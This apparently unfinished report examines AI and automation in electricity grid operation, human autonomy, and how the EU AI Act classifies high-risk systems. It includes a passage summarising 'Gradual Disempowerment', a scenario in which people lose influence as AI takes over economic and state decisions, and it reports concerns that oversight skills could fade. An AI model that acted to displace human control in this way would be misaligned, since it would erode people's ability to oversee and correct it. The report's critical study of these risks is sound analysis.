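# Automation and Human Autonomy in Critical Infrastructure: Safeguards Beyond the EU AI Act

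## How essential services are run and what AI changes

Critical infrastructure is the equipment and organisation behind services that a society cannot do without for long, such as electricity, water, transport and telecommunications. The companies that run these services automated parts of them long before anyone spoke of artificial intelligence (AI). They are now adding mostly machine learning, which means programs that engineers fit to past data instead of writing every rule by hand. Some of these programs forecast, some recommend a course of action to a person, and some act. Critics argue that the people who run and use a service can become unable to depart from what the software does. The European Union's AI Act is a law on AI that covers many sectors, and its critics and defenders disagree about whether it is enough to keep people in control of essential services.

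Electricity supply is a useful example of how the automation works, because parts of it run too fast for any person to control and other parts still depend on someone making a phone call.

### Why supply and demand must match from second to second

Power lines store practically no energy, so power stations must produce electricity as customers use it. Most large stations contain heavy spinning machines that all turn in step, and their speed sets the frequency of the alternating current, which is 50 cycles a second (50 hertz) in Europe and 60 in North America. When customers draw more power than the stations feed in, the shortfall comes out of the machines' energy of motion, so they slow down and the frequency falls. When the stations feed in too much, the frequency rises. Large deviations in either direction damage equipment.

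Engineers estimate how fast the frequency starts to fall with a short formula:

$$\frac{df}{dt} = -\frac{f_0\,\Delta P}{2HS}$$

Here $f_0$ is the normal frequency, $\Delta P$ the missing power, $S$ the combined rating of the spinning machines, and $H$ the number of seconds for which their stored energy could supply their full output. If a 1-gigawatt station fails on a fairly small 50-hertz grid with 40 gigawatts of machines and an $H$ of 4 seconds, the frequency drops by about 0.16 hertz per second. If nothing else responded, it would reach 49 hertz in a little over six seconds, and at that level equipment on the continental European grid begins to cut off blocks of customers. In practice other plants respond within that time and stop the fall well above 49 hertz, a response that no control room could organise by hand.

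### Who does what

Transmission companies move power over long distances at high voltage. Distribution companies then deliver it to customers through a system that includes substations, feeders and transformers, according to the *Modern Distribution Grid Decision Guide Volume I* from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory. R&D World's *As U.S. power demand surges, Brookhaven taps AWS* cites government figures of about 642,000 miles of high-voltage line and 6.3 million miles of distribution line in the United States. A system operator is the company that runs either kind of network, and it does not have to own the wires. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) owns none, but it manages the flow of power to more than 27 million customers from roughly 1,250 generating units, according to ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025).

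Control-room operators watch the network, instruct power stations and field crews, and are responsible for the result. Khuhro (2026) writes in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that their workload is growing, with more data and more scenarios to consider at a faster pace. He is an executive at OATI, which sells software for this problem, but ERCOT describes much the same pressure from wind, solar and rising demand.

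Aggregators, which are newer, control many small devices in homes and businesses and sell the combined response to the system operator or on the market. Regulators set or approve the rules everyone else works under but do not give orders to power stations. These rules cover what network companies may charge, what reliability standards they must meet and, in many places, who loses supply first in a shortage.

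### An ordinary day in the control room

Grid operators start planning each day with a forecast made the day before. For decades they have used statistical programs to predict demand from the weather, the hour and the calendar. Wind and solar power made supply depend on the weather too, and batteries made planning harder still, because a battery that has sold its charge by five o'clock can't supply power at eight. ERCOT has built two machine-learning tools that forecast how full the state's grid batteries will be and how much power large flexible loads will use. These loads are big customers, such as cryptocurrency mines, that can cut their use quickly. Both tools update every hour, forecasting two hours ahead in five-minute steps, and a day and a week ahead in hourly steps. The software averages forecasts from seven methods, and a separate neural network adds a forecast for some extreme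 weather.

The next step is to decide in advance which power stations will run, because some need hours to warm up. Optimisation software has long picked the cheapest combination that keeps every line within its limits, and engineers review the result. Owners also ask to switch off lines or generators for repair, and staff must check that the rest of the grid can cope without them. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) is piloting AI for this job. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* describes the tool, OATI's Genie, as a suite of agents, which are programs based on language models that carry out multi-step tasks. Each agent handles a different part of outage processing, and together they make recommendations to control-room operators in real time. OATI expects to have hundreds of them eventually. The American Public Power Association reports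 that CAISO is for now evaluating whether the tool can analyse varied data and operating procedures and streamline the work.

Once the day is under way, sensors report voltages, flows and switch positions every few seconds. Software fills the gaps in these readings and then simulates what would happen if a given line or generator failed. MISO, the system operator for 15 US states and Manitoba, runs about 10,000 of these simulations every few minutes, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *From Vision to Reality*. None of this needs AI, but language models could help the person on shift, who works from a set of screens and a stream of alarms. A bad storm can set off more alarms than anyone can read. In April 2026 EPRI (2026), the US power industry's research institute, had an assistant called aLLarMa open for testing. A control-room operator types a question in plain English, and the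 software ranks the critical alarms and summarises how they relate to the equipment on the network. Choi, in *Control Room of the Future*, presents a similar alarm tool that runs on a company's own computers. That matters because ERCOT lists the security standards that restrict its use of cloud services among the barriers to adopting machine learning.

Automatic systems correct the power grid all day, mostly unseen. Turbine governors open the valves when the frequency drops, and a central program slightly adjusts the output of selected plants every few seconds. In Texas, another program, called security-constrained economic dispatch, resets the output of power stations about every five minutes at the lowest cost the transmission lines allow. The control-room operator handles what the programs do not cover: calling up an extra plant, switching a line to reroute power or, at worst, ordering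 distribution companies to cut off customers.

These older programs go wrong too. ERCOT found that most pricing anomalies in its real-time market came from incorrect data fed into the dispatch program, and that some errors could go undetected by its rule-based checks for over six months. It lists a machine-learning detector for such anomalies among its current uses of AI, although it described the tool as still in development in August 2025.

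When a tree falls on a power line, protective equipment disconnects the line in a fraction of a second and often reconnects it moments later, because many faults on overhead lines clear by themselves. If the fault persists, automatic switches on some distribution networks isolate the damaged stretch and feed the rest from another direction. Crews then repair the damage. After a wide blackout, people do most of the work of restoring power. They start the few power stations that need no outside supply, then reconnect customers in blocks small enough for those stations to carry. AI has made little visible difference to outage response. ERCOT suggests that language models could predict restoration times and help rank repairs, but it has not adopted either use.

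### Automatic protection, decision support and automated control

It helps to sort all this equipment by who decides, and when.

Automatic protection is fast equipment, usually not AI, that disconnects lines, plants or customers when a measurement crosses a limit. For example, an under-frequency relay in a substation measures the grid's frequency and opens a switch if the frequency falls to a preset value. Engineers decide beforehand what that value is and which customers the switch will disconnect.

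Decision support is software that informs or recommends while a person decides. ERCOT's battery forecast is an example, because an engineer who doubts it can hold extra reserve.

Automated control is software or equipment that acts without a person approving each action. Orkney, a group of islands off the north coast of Scotland, has used it on its electricity grid since 2009. Wind farms there share power lines too small to carry their full output, so software compares live measurements with the lines' limits and turns generators down when necessary. This allowed more wind farms to connect than the lines could otherwise have taken.

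The line between advice and control is less clear in practice than in the definitions. If a control-room operator has thirty seconds to act on a recommendation in a situation they have never faced, the recommendation still counts as decision support, but the operator may have very little left to decide.

### Flexible devices and the signals that steer them

For most of the industry's history, balancing meant adjusting power stations to follow demand. Companies increasingly adjust demand as well. A flexibility asset is a device, such as a battery, vehicle charger or heat pump, whose power use can be shifted to another time to help the network.

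Controlling such devices requires signals in both directions. A car charger reports that a car has arrived, how much charge it needs and how fast it is drawing power. The driver may add a time by which the car must be ready. The aggregator uses thousands of these reports to calculate how much demand it could shift, and offers that amount to the system operator. If the operator accepts, the aggregator's software instructs each charger to pause, slow down or resume, and the chargers' readings confirm that they responded. Pausing 10,000 chargers drawing 7 kilowatts each removes 70 megawatts of demand, as much as a small power station produces. Nobody approves each pause individually, so this is automated control of equipment in people's garages.

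Some devices respond to prices rather than direct commands, so the system operator may not see them at all. ERCOT proposes using machine learning to find small local generators and batteries by looking for dips in demand at substations when prices rise.

### How far deployment had gone by October 2026

In August 2026, EPRI (2026) said that AI was "rapidly moving from pilot projects to real-world deployment" across the energy sector. It said this while launching SAFERai.power, an initiative to build a common risk framework and a toolkit for judging whether AI systems are ready for utilities to use, so it had some interest in the trend being real. Since the industry is still building a common test of readiness, it is presumably deploying some AI systems without one.

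A year earlier, ERCOT had given a more cautious account. It wrote that adoption had been slow, partly because engineers find it hard to see how the models reach their results. Much of its data was incomplete or scattered, and it had hired and trained staff for their knowledge of power systems, not machine learning. It saw a possible role for language models in recommending emergency actions, including cutting off customers, but warned that they are not adapted to physical principles and have limited reliability in critical applications. These accounts are compatible if deployment means forecasting and analysis. Latitude Media reports that Duke Energy, a large US utility, already uses AI to simulate power flows.

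Research money is also going into grid foundation models, which are more ambitious. *Generative Artificial Intelligence for the Power Grid*, from the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), describes a foundation model as a large model that developers train once on varied data and then reuse for many tasks. For a grid, the data are voltages, flows and demand instead of text. IBM Research and its partners have released one such model, GENCO, which does three standard calculations: how much power flows through each line, which generator settings would cost least, and what state the grid is in when measurements are sparse or noisy. Brookhaven reports that GENCO is up to 30 times faster than a conventional solver on power flows and up to 85 times faster on least-cost settings, where its answers come within 0.3% of the optimum. Its power-flow errors, however, are about as large as those of the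 rougher approximation that the industry uses when it needs quick results.

The developers tested GENCO on a full year of operating data from Hydro-Québec's 1,200-node transmission network, which is better evidence than the usual synthetic benchmarks. They recommend using it alongside existing real-time operating tools, not as a replacement. GENCO would screen most cases, and any results that break physical laws or operating limits would be flagged and sent to a conventional solver. Catching errors therefore depends on the flagging, because results that pass are not checked again. The model also cannot yet reliably handle an entirely unfamiliar network without further training.

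Much of the US funding comes through the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up science with AI that began with an executive order on 24 November 2025. One of its targets is to make decisions on new grid connections up to 100 times faster, according to POWER Magazine's *DOE Details 26 Genesis Mission AI Challenges* (2026). In July 2026, the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) named 278 projects but cautioned that selection was not a commitment to fund them. By 8 October the total was 297, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Only a small part of this seems to concern the grid. Of the 45 first-phase projects on PNNL's list, three have titles related to power networks. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase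 II Projects* (2026) reports that the 12 larger awards made in October, worth 159 million dollars in total, go to subjects such as fusion, rare earths and particle accelerators.

The main grid award funds a three-year, $14.2 million project to develop the next generation of grid foundation model. The project aims to simulate a billion scenarios in 24 hours, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Brookhaven Lab to Lead $14M AI Project for Nation's Electric Grid* (2026). The scenarios concern where new loads such as data centres could connect, so the model is chiefly a planning tool. ExecutiveGov's *BNL to Lead Development of AI-Based Electric Grid Model* reports that several utilities and the New York system operator are partners, and that participating utilities supply operating data.

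The Genesis awards also include tools to support operators in real time, according to Larson (2026) in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*. Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind* describes one agent-based system under the programme that already exists as a research prototype. A control-room operator asks a question in ordinary language, and language models divide the work among specialised agents. One agent might schedule generation while another uses a hurricane forecast to identify equipment likely to fail. Because language models can produce plausible but false figures, established engineering programs do all the arithmetic, and the system verifies results before showing them. Argonne's researchers tried the system on standard test grids with several language models, including GPT-5, and found that it consistently gave correct results. These tests provide evidence about the calculations,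 but little about how a tired operator on a night shift would use the answers.

None of the AI systems named here, from ERCOT's forecasts to GridMind, opens a switch or changes a generator's output on its own. Published evidence suggests that grid operators use AI mainly to support their decisions, alongside many older automated controls that few people would call AI.

### What people can lose

Human autonomy here means people's ability to make and carry out their own decisions. An automated service can reduce it in several places.

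Operator discretion is the ability of the people running a service to choose an action other than the automated one. A control-room operator has this discretion if she can order another power station on when she distrusts the forecast. She loses it if the software rejects the order or if she no longer knows enough to doubt the forecast.

User choice is the ability of households and firms to decide how they use the service and their own devices. For example, a driver may need a full battery at midnight for a trip that the aggregator's software could not predict. He has user choice if he can make the car charge now.

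Public control is the ability of a community, through its institutions, to set and change how a service is run. Suppose a regulator decides that customers near hospitals should no longer be the last to lose power in a shortage. The community has public control if the power companies can find and change the part of the software that sets this order, and rather less if only a supplier's staff abroad can do so.

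A gain in one person's autonomy can be a loss in another's. Remote command of 10,000 car chargers gives the control-room operator a new option by taking a decision away from 10,000 drivers.

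## Whose autonomy is at stake, and does the argument hold?

In *Governing AI in Electricity Systems* (2021), Niet, van Est and Veraart stated the worry about automation and autonomy fairly precisely. They were researchers at Eindhoven University of Technology and the Rathenau Instituut, a Dutch institute that studies the social effects of technology. They examined the European Commission's April 2021 proposal for an AI Act, which went through many changes before the EU adopted the law in 2024.

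### The argument in steps

Autonomy is one of five risks in the article, alongside opaque software, cyberattacks, dominant platforms and manipulated prices, and it takes up only two paragraphs. Niet and colleagues do not number their premises, but the reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. Software that manages flexibility assets automatically takes decisions out of the system operator's hands, when it could have supported them.
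2. The system operator then has few or no ways to depart from the path the software follows.
3. Changing the software is hard, because the system operator may neither own it nor have developed it.
4. The proposed Act sets no limit on how far automation may go.
5. Human freedom can therefore shrink to the path that somebody programmed.

The conclusion is only that this can happen, which is hard to refute but not very informative, since almost any automatic system could leave people stuck if nobody planned for exceptions. It becomes useful once we know when and for whom the premises are true. Niet and colleagues draw a conclusion about human freedom, but they mostly have the system operator in mind, which is a company. A company's loss of options does not by itself reduce a person's autonomy. It matters because control-room operators, customers and communities act through the company, and the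 loss can affect them quite differently.

Niet and colleagues cite John Danaher's *Automation and Utopia* (2019), a book of philosophy, among other works for the claim that automation closes off other paths. The claim therefore rests at least partly on general reasoning about automation rather than on observations of a grid. Danaher's own view also fits the argument a little awkwardly. He thinks that automating work is desirable, because work is bad for most people most of the time, and that the threat comes from automating life more generally. On that view, losing decisions to automation might be a problem for households but is not obviously one for control-room operators.

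### Testing the premises on a parked car

Suppose a household signs its car charger up with an aggregator. The car gets home at six in the evening, leaves at seven the next morning and needs 20 kilowatt-hours. A 7-kilowatt charger delivers that in just under three hours, which leaves about ten hours to spare, and the aggregator's software chooses when the car charges.

Whether automated management replaces anyone's choice depends on what came before it. Niet and colleagues compare it with a person who manages flexible devices by hand, helped by AI that shows how much flexibility each area has available. Compared with that person, a control-room operator who leaves everything to the software has clearly lost some control. But most operators never made decisions about parked cars, which drew power as soon as someone plugged them in, so compared with that arrangement the operator has gained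 an option. The household gives up hour-by-hour control that it probably seldom used. If the app accepts a departure time, the household can also state a preference that an ordinary charger couldn't receive. The effect on the community is harder to judge. When there isn't enough capacity for every car, someone's software now determines whose car waits, and a regulator can set rules for that only if it knows that the software ranks customers.

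Departing from the programmed path is also easier for some people than for others. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, borrows three terms from the debate about military drones. A human is "in the loop" if the system acts only on her command, "on the loop" if it acts by itself but she can override it, and "out of the loop" if it acts without oversight or override. A single charging system can put people in all three positions. The control-room operator is in the loop for the whole block of demand, because nothing pauses until she accepts the aggregator's offer. She is out of the loop for any single charger, and she can't exempt an on-call nurse's car unless a programmer provided for that. The nurse is on the loop if her app has a button that starts charging at once. The town's residents as a group are out of the loop until someone next revises the rules. Whether such a system keeps "a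 human in the loop" therefore depends on which human and which decision is meant.

Danaher adds that people in or on the loop may be poorly equipped to second-guess a system too complex for anyone to understand. This is hardly a problem for the nurse, who knows when she needs her car and can overrule the algorithm without understanding it. It is a much bigger problem for control room operators, who would usually overrule the software because of what they believe about the state of the grid, and who get much of their knowledge of the grid from software.

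On ownership, Niet and colleagues report that system operators often buy AI from IT companies and start-ups without being experts in how it works. They add that this is already happening in some micro-grids, small local networks that can run separately from the main grid. Ownership probably matters less than they suggest. ERCOT runs the Texas grid without owning any of the wires, and a network company can buy a protective relay from a manufacturer and still choose its threshold. The company needs the right and the means to change the settings that matter in time. Similarly, the household owns both the car and the charger, but it may still be unable to charge at six o'clock if only the aggregator's server can send the command. The supplier's identity matters more for public control, because a regulator has powers over the local network company and may have none over a software firm in another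 country.

The article treats dominant platforms as a risk to the market, but they also affect autonomy. Large platforms spread their costs over more users and can offer better service at lower prices, so a market that begins with many aggregators may end up with one or two. A household's right to switch aggregators would then give it little choice.

The premise that nothing limits automation concerned a single bill. Niet and colleagues judged that the bill partially addressed the risk, because it required intervention to be possible at all times and would help users understand their systems. Technical standards, contracts and engineers' caution also limit automation. Grid operators have so far mostly limited AI to giving advice. Most of the published examples come from North America, so they are evidence that companies can show restraint without the AI Act, but little evidence of what the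 Act does.

The 2021 conclusion therefore holds only for some people under some arrangements. It applies to a driver whose charger can be controlled only from a remote server, but not to her neighbour whose charger has a working manual switch, even if the same software schedules both cars.

### Autonomy among other public values

Niet then studied how people in the Dutch electricity sector see these matters. University Fund Eindhoven, which helped finance the research from a private donation, says the central question is how public governance can guide the sector's use of AI from the perspective of public values. Niet uses "public values" to mean the norms and rights that a society finds important to uphold.

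*Public values in power* (2022), a conference paper from the same university, draws on interviews with actors in different parts of the Dutch electricity system and an analysis of the narratives in documents that several of them had published. Several actors named sustainability, reliability, affordability, equity and equality, and balances of power as priorities. Autonomy is not on the list, although "balances of power" comes close to public control. The researchers warn that a value nobody mentioned can still matter, and that its absence indicates what is missing from the debate. The result therefore doesn't support the idea that the sector was already worried about autonomy, and it may help explain why companies would not protect autonomy unprompted. Because the study examines what organisations say, it can't show whether anyone had lost the ability to decide.

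In a later study, *Societal impacts of AI integration in the EU electricity market*, Niet, Van den Berghe and van Est (2023) did find autonomy at risk when they analysed what AI could do to the Dutch market. They found that AI's speed and accuracy could make supply more sustainable, reliable and affordable by making room for more wind and solar power. The effects on equality and the balance of power were uncertain. AI may let more people take an active part in the market by relieving them of certain tasks, but the added complexity shuts out those with fewer resources. The digital infrastructure that AI needs also challenges security, privacy, the controllability of the technology and the autonomy of market actors.

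These findings are mostly about what could happen, and they don't show how many households or firms have lost anything. Still, they usefully add inequality to the 2021 argument. A factory with an energy manager can compare aggregators, read the contract and keep its own controls, while a pensioner with a heat pump may have to accept whatever the installer set up. As one remedy, the researchers suggest an open-access database of AI programs for newcomers such as energy cooperatives, which would at least let a small group use software that no aggregator controls.

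Niet's dissertation takes a different approach to rules. In *Responsible use of AI in the electricity market*, an article in Cursor, the university's news outlet, she says that trying to contain technologies makes little sense because they develop so fast. She would have regulators start from shared values and ask whether a system serves them. They could then reject an AI system that does not contribute to a reliable energy supply, whatever technique it used. This approach is still compatible with the 2021 complaint that no rule limited automation, since a test of values could rule out a particular kind of automation.

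The test's result depends heavily on which values it includes. A regulator who tested only for reliability would approve a reliable system that nobody could override. Niet also describes a weakness that would affect any such test. Actors tend to widen or narrow a value's meaning rather than call it unimportant, and can end up meeting the formal requirement without protecting the value. This could happen to autonomy. An aggregator could define it as the right to cancel the contract, point to a cancellation form on its website, and still leave the driver with an uncharged car that night.

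### Objections to the argument

Engineers can fairly object that grids have always relied on automatic devices, and that in the first seconds after a large power station fails, nobody ever had any discretion for AI to take away. This shows that automatic action does not always reduce someone's autonomy, but it does less to answer the concern about who controls the software. A regulator can read a relay's preset threshold, argue about it with the engineers and have it changed, so people still decide in advance how the relay will act. If a model instead learned from data when to disconnect customers, and neither the network company nor the regulator could predict what it would do in a given case, people would no longer make that decision even in advance.

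Reliable supply is also a condition of autonomy. In a long winter blackout people can't heat their homes, call for help or, in a tall building, get water from the tap, and the right to overrule a charging app does little to help them. Some loss of choice may therefore leave people freer overall. Niet and colleagues could accept this and still want an override, because it protects the supply when the software is biased or under attack and, as they point out, may need to be overruled.

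But people may be entitled to ask for more than good results. Danaher uses the word algocracy for governance in which computer algorithms structure and constrain what people can do. He adapts an argument from the philosopher David Estlund. If good outcomes make public decisions legitimate, and some people are better than others at finding those outcomes, then it seems that those people should hold power. By the same reasoning, if software is better at finding them, public decisions should be handed to software. Danaher agrees that outcomes count, but he thinks that a legitimate procedure must also let people take part in it and understand it. His main worry is that algorithms are opaque to human reason.

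*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* replies that this is too simple. Opacity makes a decision illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights, or of obligations towards the public, and algorithms do not seem to be bound by such obligations as human rulers are. The point about opacity seems right for electricity. Few customers could explain how a relay works, but hardly anyone feels misgoverned by one. A household has a better complaint if it loses power in every planned cut and can neither find out why nor get the order reviewed. The point about algorithms' obligations matters less here, because people can hold the company behind the software to its own.

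Many people would also rather not make these decisions at all. Danaher (2020), in *Freedom in an Age of Algocracy*, counts this in favour of automation. Algorithms can filter choices so that people feel less overwhelmed, and can make some decisions for them, which leaves more attention for other decisions. But he also says that such systems can manipulate people's choices, or oblige them to live within the system's constraints if they want to avoid interference. A driver might have fewer decisions to make about charging, but have to come home at the same time every day to avoid the app's penalties.

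The household also signed up voluntarily. People exercise autonomy when they delegate a chore, just as they do when they hire an accountant, so forbidding them to delegate would be an odd way to defend their autonomy. The 2021 argument has a gap here because its premises leave out consent. A driver who chose automated charging after considering the alternatives is not less free just because software now sets the hours.

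The person who consents to automation is not always the person who lives with the result. A landlord may sign the contract for a tenant's charger, and when a system operator automates its own decisions, it does so for millions of customers who never heard about it. Consent can also become outdated. A household that agreed to automated charging when one person drove to an office may want something else after a baby arrives, so the original agreement only helps if the household can change it later.

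### Delegation and dependence

Delegation therefore differs from dependence in that people can take the decision back. The two may look the same on an ordinary evening, when the car is fully charged by seven and nobody has touched the app, until someone wants to make the decision themselves.

Some philosophers would say that the difference matters even if nobody ever does. *Freedom, Agency, and Information Technology* describes republican freedom, which requires that nobody hold arbitrary power over a person. On this view, the mere possibility of such interference makes her unfree. An aggregator might honour every request to charge immediately but still be able to remove the button in the next update, in which case the household charges its car only by permission. The power has to be arbitrary, because otherwise customers would be unfree in nearly every dealing with a large company. If a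 contract or a regulator prevents the aggregator from removing the button at will, the household is in a much better position, even though the app looks the same.

The same text gives the example of a voter who uses a wheelchair. Nobody forbids her to vote, but the polling place has stairs, no ramp and no other way to cast a ballot, so she is not free to vote. Many formal rights to override a machine could be just as unusable. A household may have the right to leave its aggregator, for example, but own a charger that stops working if it leaves. To withdraw in practice, people need another way to get the job done, and they need to be able to switch to it before it is too late to matter. They must also be able to afford the switch, and a large exit fee leaves the choice only to those who can pay.

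Autonomy also depends on skill. A control-room operator may be allowed to switch the software off at any time, but if she has not done its job herself for ten years, she may be unable to take over. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on general-purpose AI and was written with guidance from over 100 experts. It defines autonomy as a capacity for self-rule, which requires values of one's own and the opportunity, ability and freedom to act on them. Both requirements depend on competence. As evidence that competence can fade, the report cites a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by 6% three months after AI support was introduced. The study measured skills in a different job, so it does not show how quickly control-room skills fade.

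Delegation can turn into dependence through steps that are each reasonable on their own, without anyone deciding that it should. For example, a company automates a task and keeps the old procedure as a backup. Then the people who knew the procedure retire, a supplier stops making the spare parts, and a manager who needs to save money notices that nobody has used the backup for years.

However, dependence is not always a wrong. Nobody can opt out of the relays that protect the grid, and everyone would be worse off if each customer could. People who can't leave an arrangement have a stronger claim to a say in how it runs, so public control is most important in services where user choice is impractical.

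### When everyone depends on the same software

It can also be easy for any one person to withdraw but impossible for everyone to do so together. A transformer that can carry 400 kilowatts might serve 100 homes, each with an electric car like the one above. On a winter evening, the homes use 150 kilowatts for everything else. If half the cars start charging at once, they add 350 kilowatts and overload the transformer. If software spreads all the charging over twelve hours, the cars add about 170 kilowatts on average, and the total stays within the transformer's capacity. The network company avoids buying a larger transformer, which saves its customers money.

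Each resident delegated charging to the software voluntarily, but as a group they have become dependent on it. One driver on the street, or even ten, can press "charge now" without harm. But if the residents voted to get rid of the software, they couldn't go back to charging whenever they liked, because the existing network works only if something delays charging for most of the cars. They would have to pay for a new transformer or ration charging some other way.

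Orkney's grid is in a similar position. If the software that turns down its wind farms stopped for good, the system operator would have to restrict them more heavily or build more lines. This working grid therefore depends on automation, though it has a tolerable fallback.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a much larger claim of this kind about economies, cultures and states. They argue that these systems serve human interests partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems need human work and thought to function. As AI replaces that work, the second reason weakens. A government that taxes AI profits instead of wages has less incentive to keep its citizens educated or content, much as states that rely on oil revenue tend to be less responsive to their people. This can happen without any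 AI seizing power. Companies and governments hand over decisions to AI because those that hold back fall behind, and then use their influence to make further handovers easier.

In the milder version, which the paper calls relative disempowerment, people may remain prosperous while losing influence over what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. Kulveit and colleagues write that in this case an economy that serves mostly AI might stop maintaining the supply infrastructure that people need to survive.

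Parts of this argument fit electricity better than others. Aggregators compete, so one that lets its customers override the software freely may lose business to a rival that can promise system operators a more reliable response. A network company usually has no rival in its area, and a regulator can allow it to charge for keeping trained people and manual equipment. Kulveit and colleagues also describe firms that stop investing in human skills because they expect to automate the work. This could hurt a control room sooner than the automation itself, if young engineers decide that the job has no future. The claim about human labour seems less relevant here. Very few electricity customers work for their supplier, and they influence it mainly through regulators and elections, so their position depends on whether the state keeps listening to them.

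The paper is almost entirely argument, based on historical comparisons and a simplified model of wages. Good measures of lost influence do not exist yet, so it proposes some, such as the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this family of scenarios, observes that they all assume AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. The forecast is therefore no more reliable than that assumption.

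Bengio and colleagues are cautious as well. They report that some researchers argue weakened decision-making skills could leave people less able to oversee AI in critical sectors. They also consider whether small losses of autonomy could accumulate across economic, political and social systems until they cause broader harm. But they call these possibilities "highly speculative" and say that methods for detecting such effects are lacking. Their caution is unlikely to come from hostility to the idea, since Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, belonged to the report's writing group.

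This is much easier to measure for a street transformer. A network company can estimate how much demand would return if the charging software stopped, and compare that with the transformer's capacity. If demand would exceed capacity by more each year, residents would be losing the option of switching the software off, and they could find that out while they could still afford a larger transformer.

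## What the EU AI Act requires and where it stops

The AI Act does not require a network company to check whether a street could function without its charging software. The Act is mostly product-safety law. It bans a few uses of AI, sets strict requirements for high-risk systems, and leaves most others largely unregulated. The Florence School of Regulation's *The AI Act in the electricity sector* quotes the European Commission as expecting no regulatory requirements for the "vast majority" of AI systems. Anyone using the Act to keep people in control of an essential service therefore has to establish whether the software is high-risk.

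The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation redefined one of the key terms and postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

### How to tell whether a system is high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. Under point 2, a system is high-risk if its provider intends it as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, so a network company that builds its own tool is also a provider.

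The Act applies only to AI, which it defines as software that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. A relay with a fixed threshold doesn't do this, and the Act's preamble excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. The software that reduces the output of Orkney's wind farms may therefore fall outside the Act, even though it acts without human approval.

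Whether a system is high-risk also depends on who uses it. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), point 2 applies only if the user is a "critical entity", a status that national governments give to particular organisations under a separate directive on resilience. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that the same software can therefore be high-risk at one company and not at another. Companies don't have to tell suppliers that they have this status, so a supplier may not know whether its product is high-risk. The Commission responds that a buyer can demand compliance in the contract without giving the reason.

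Most of the difficulty lies in the term "safety component". Under the EU's new definition, a component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A new paragraph excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of things like performance optimisation, efficiency, automation or convenience, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. Automation alone therefore never makes a system high-risk. A program could make every decision in a control room and stay outside point 2 if its purpose was efficiency and its failure would not endanger health and safety.

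Recital 55, part of the preamble that helps courts interpret the Act, describes safety components in infrastructure more narrowly. They directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, or people and property, but the infrastructure does not need them to function. The recital's examples are water-pressure monitoring and fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centres, and it excludes components used only for cybersecurity. The condition about functioning is awkward for a power grid because people have most reason to want an override for software the grid depends on, and that dependence counts against calling the software a safety component. The Commission's draft applies the condition inconsistently. It includes a system that detects overweight vehicles on weak bridges, partly because staff can manage the bridges without it, but excludes a traffic-flow tool, partly because traffic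 systems can function without it.

A system that meets all these conditions can still be exempt from high-risk classification under Article 6(3). The exception covers systems that only perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of finished human work, look for patterns in past decisions without replacing human review, or prepare for an assessment. The provider itself decides whether the exception applies and must document that decision. It cannot use the exception for a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things like their behaviour or movements.

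McCann FitzGerald expects the exception to be of little use in infrastructure, because software that directly protects equipment does more than a minor supporting task. The European Commission adds that a provider can't avoid high-risk classification just by requiring human involvement or splitting a system into modules. The point about modules could matter to a European company that bought a suite of agents like the one CAISO is piloting, because the Commission would assess linked agents together if they jointly served a high-risk purpose.

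### The Commission's electricity examples

The Commission published its guidelines in draft on 19 May 2026. *Critical Infrastructure*, the Commission's help page for the Act, still refers to them as a draft, and the Florence School of Regulation expects the final version by the end of 2026. The final version will not be legally binding, though courts may take it into account. The draft predates the new definition of a safety component.

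Only two of its nine electricity examples are high-risk. One is a system of cameras, radar or drone controls that protects a site's perimeter. The other detects anomalies in data while the grid is running, to monitor critical functions such as load distribution, stability or shutdown and support decisions about them.

The Commission leaves out the other seven:

- a demand forecast used to optimise the grid;
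- an assistant that predicts consumption and gives recommendations;
- cybersecurity monitoring;
- a program that checks photographs of installed meters;
- a system that warns the control room of impending outages;
- a tool that analyses anomalies in operating data, for staff to check or as a basis for later improvements;
- a forecast of grid imbalances, for example over 15 minutes.

The Commission's reasons are not always consistent. Two of the nine tools detect anomalies in grid data and show them to a person, but the Commission barely explains in its descriptions why only one is high-risk. Presumably the link to critical functions makes the difference. The Commission excludes the outage warning partly because it doesn't act on its own and only gives the control room more options, yet elsewhere it insists that human involvement cannot take a system out of Annex III.

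The imbalance forecast is the hardest exclusion to defend. The Commission accepts that errors in it could affect grid stability and lead to malfunctions in supply, but finds no direct link to harm. Yet the consequences of a malfunction can make a system a safety component, whatever its stated purpose. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, makes this point, and the amended Article 6 now states it expressly. Under the current draft, almost none of the duties apply to the forecast, which shapes what a control-room operator expects in the next quarter of an hour, although all of them apply to a security camera on a substation fence.

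### Four systems classified

The first three systems here belong to a transmission company that its government has designated as a critical entity.

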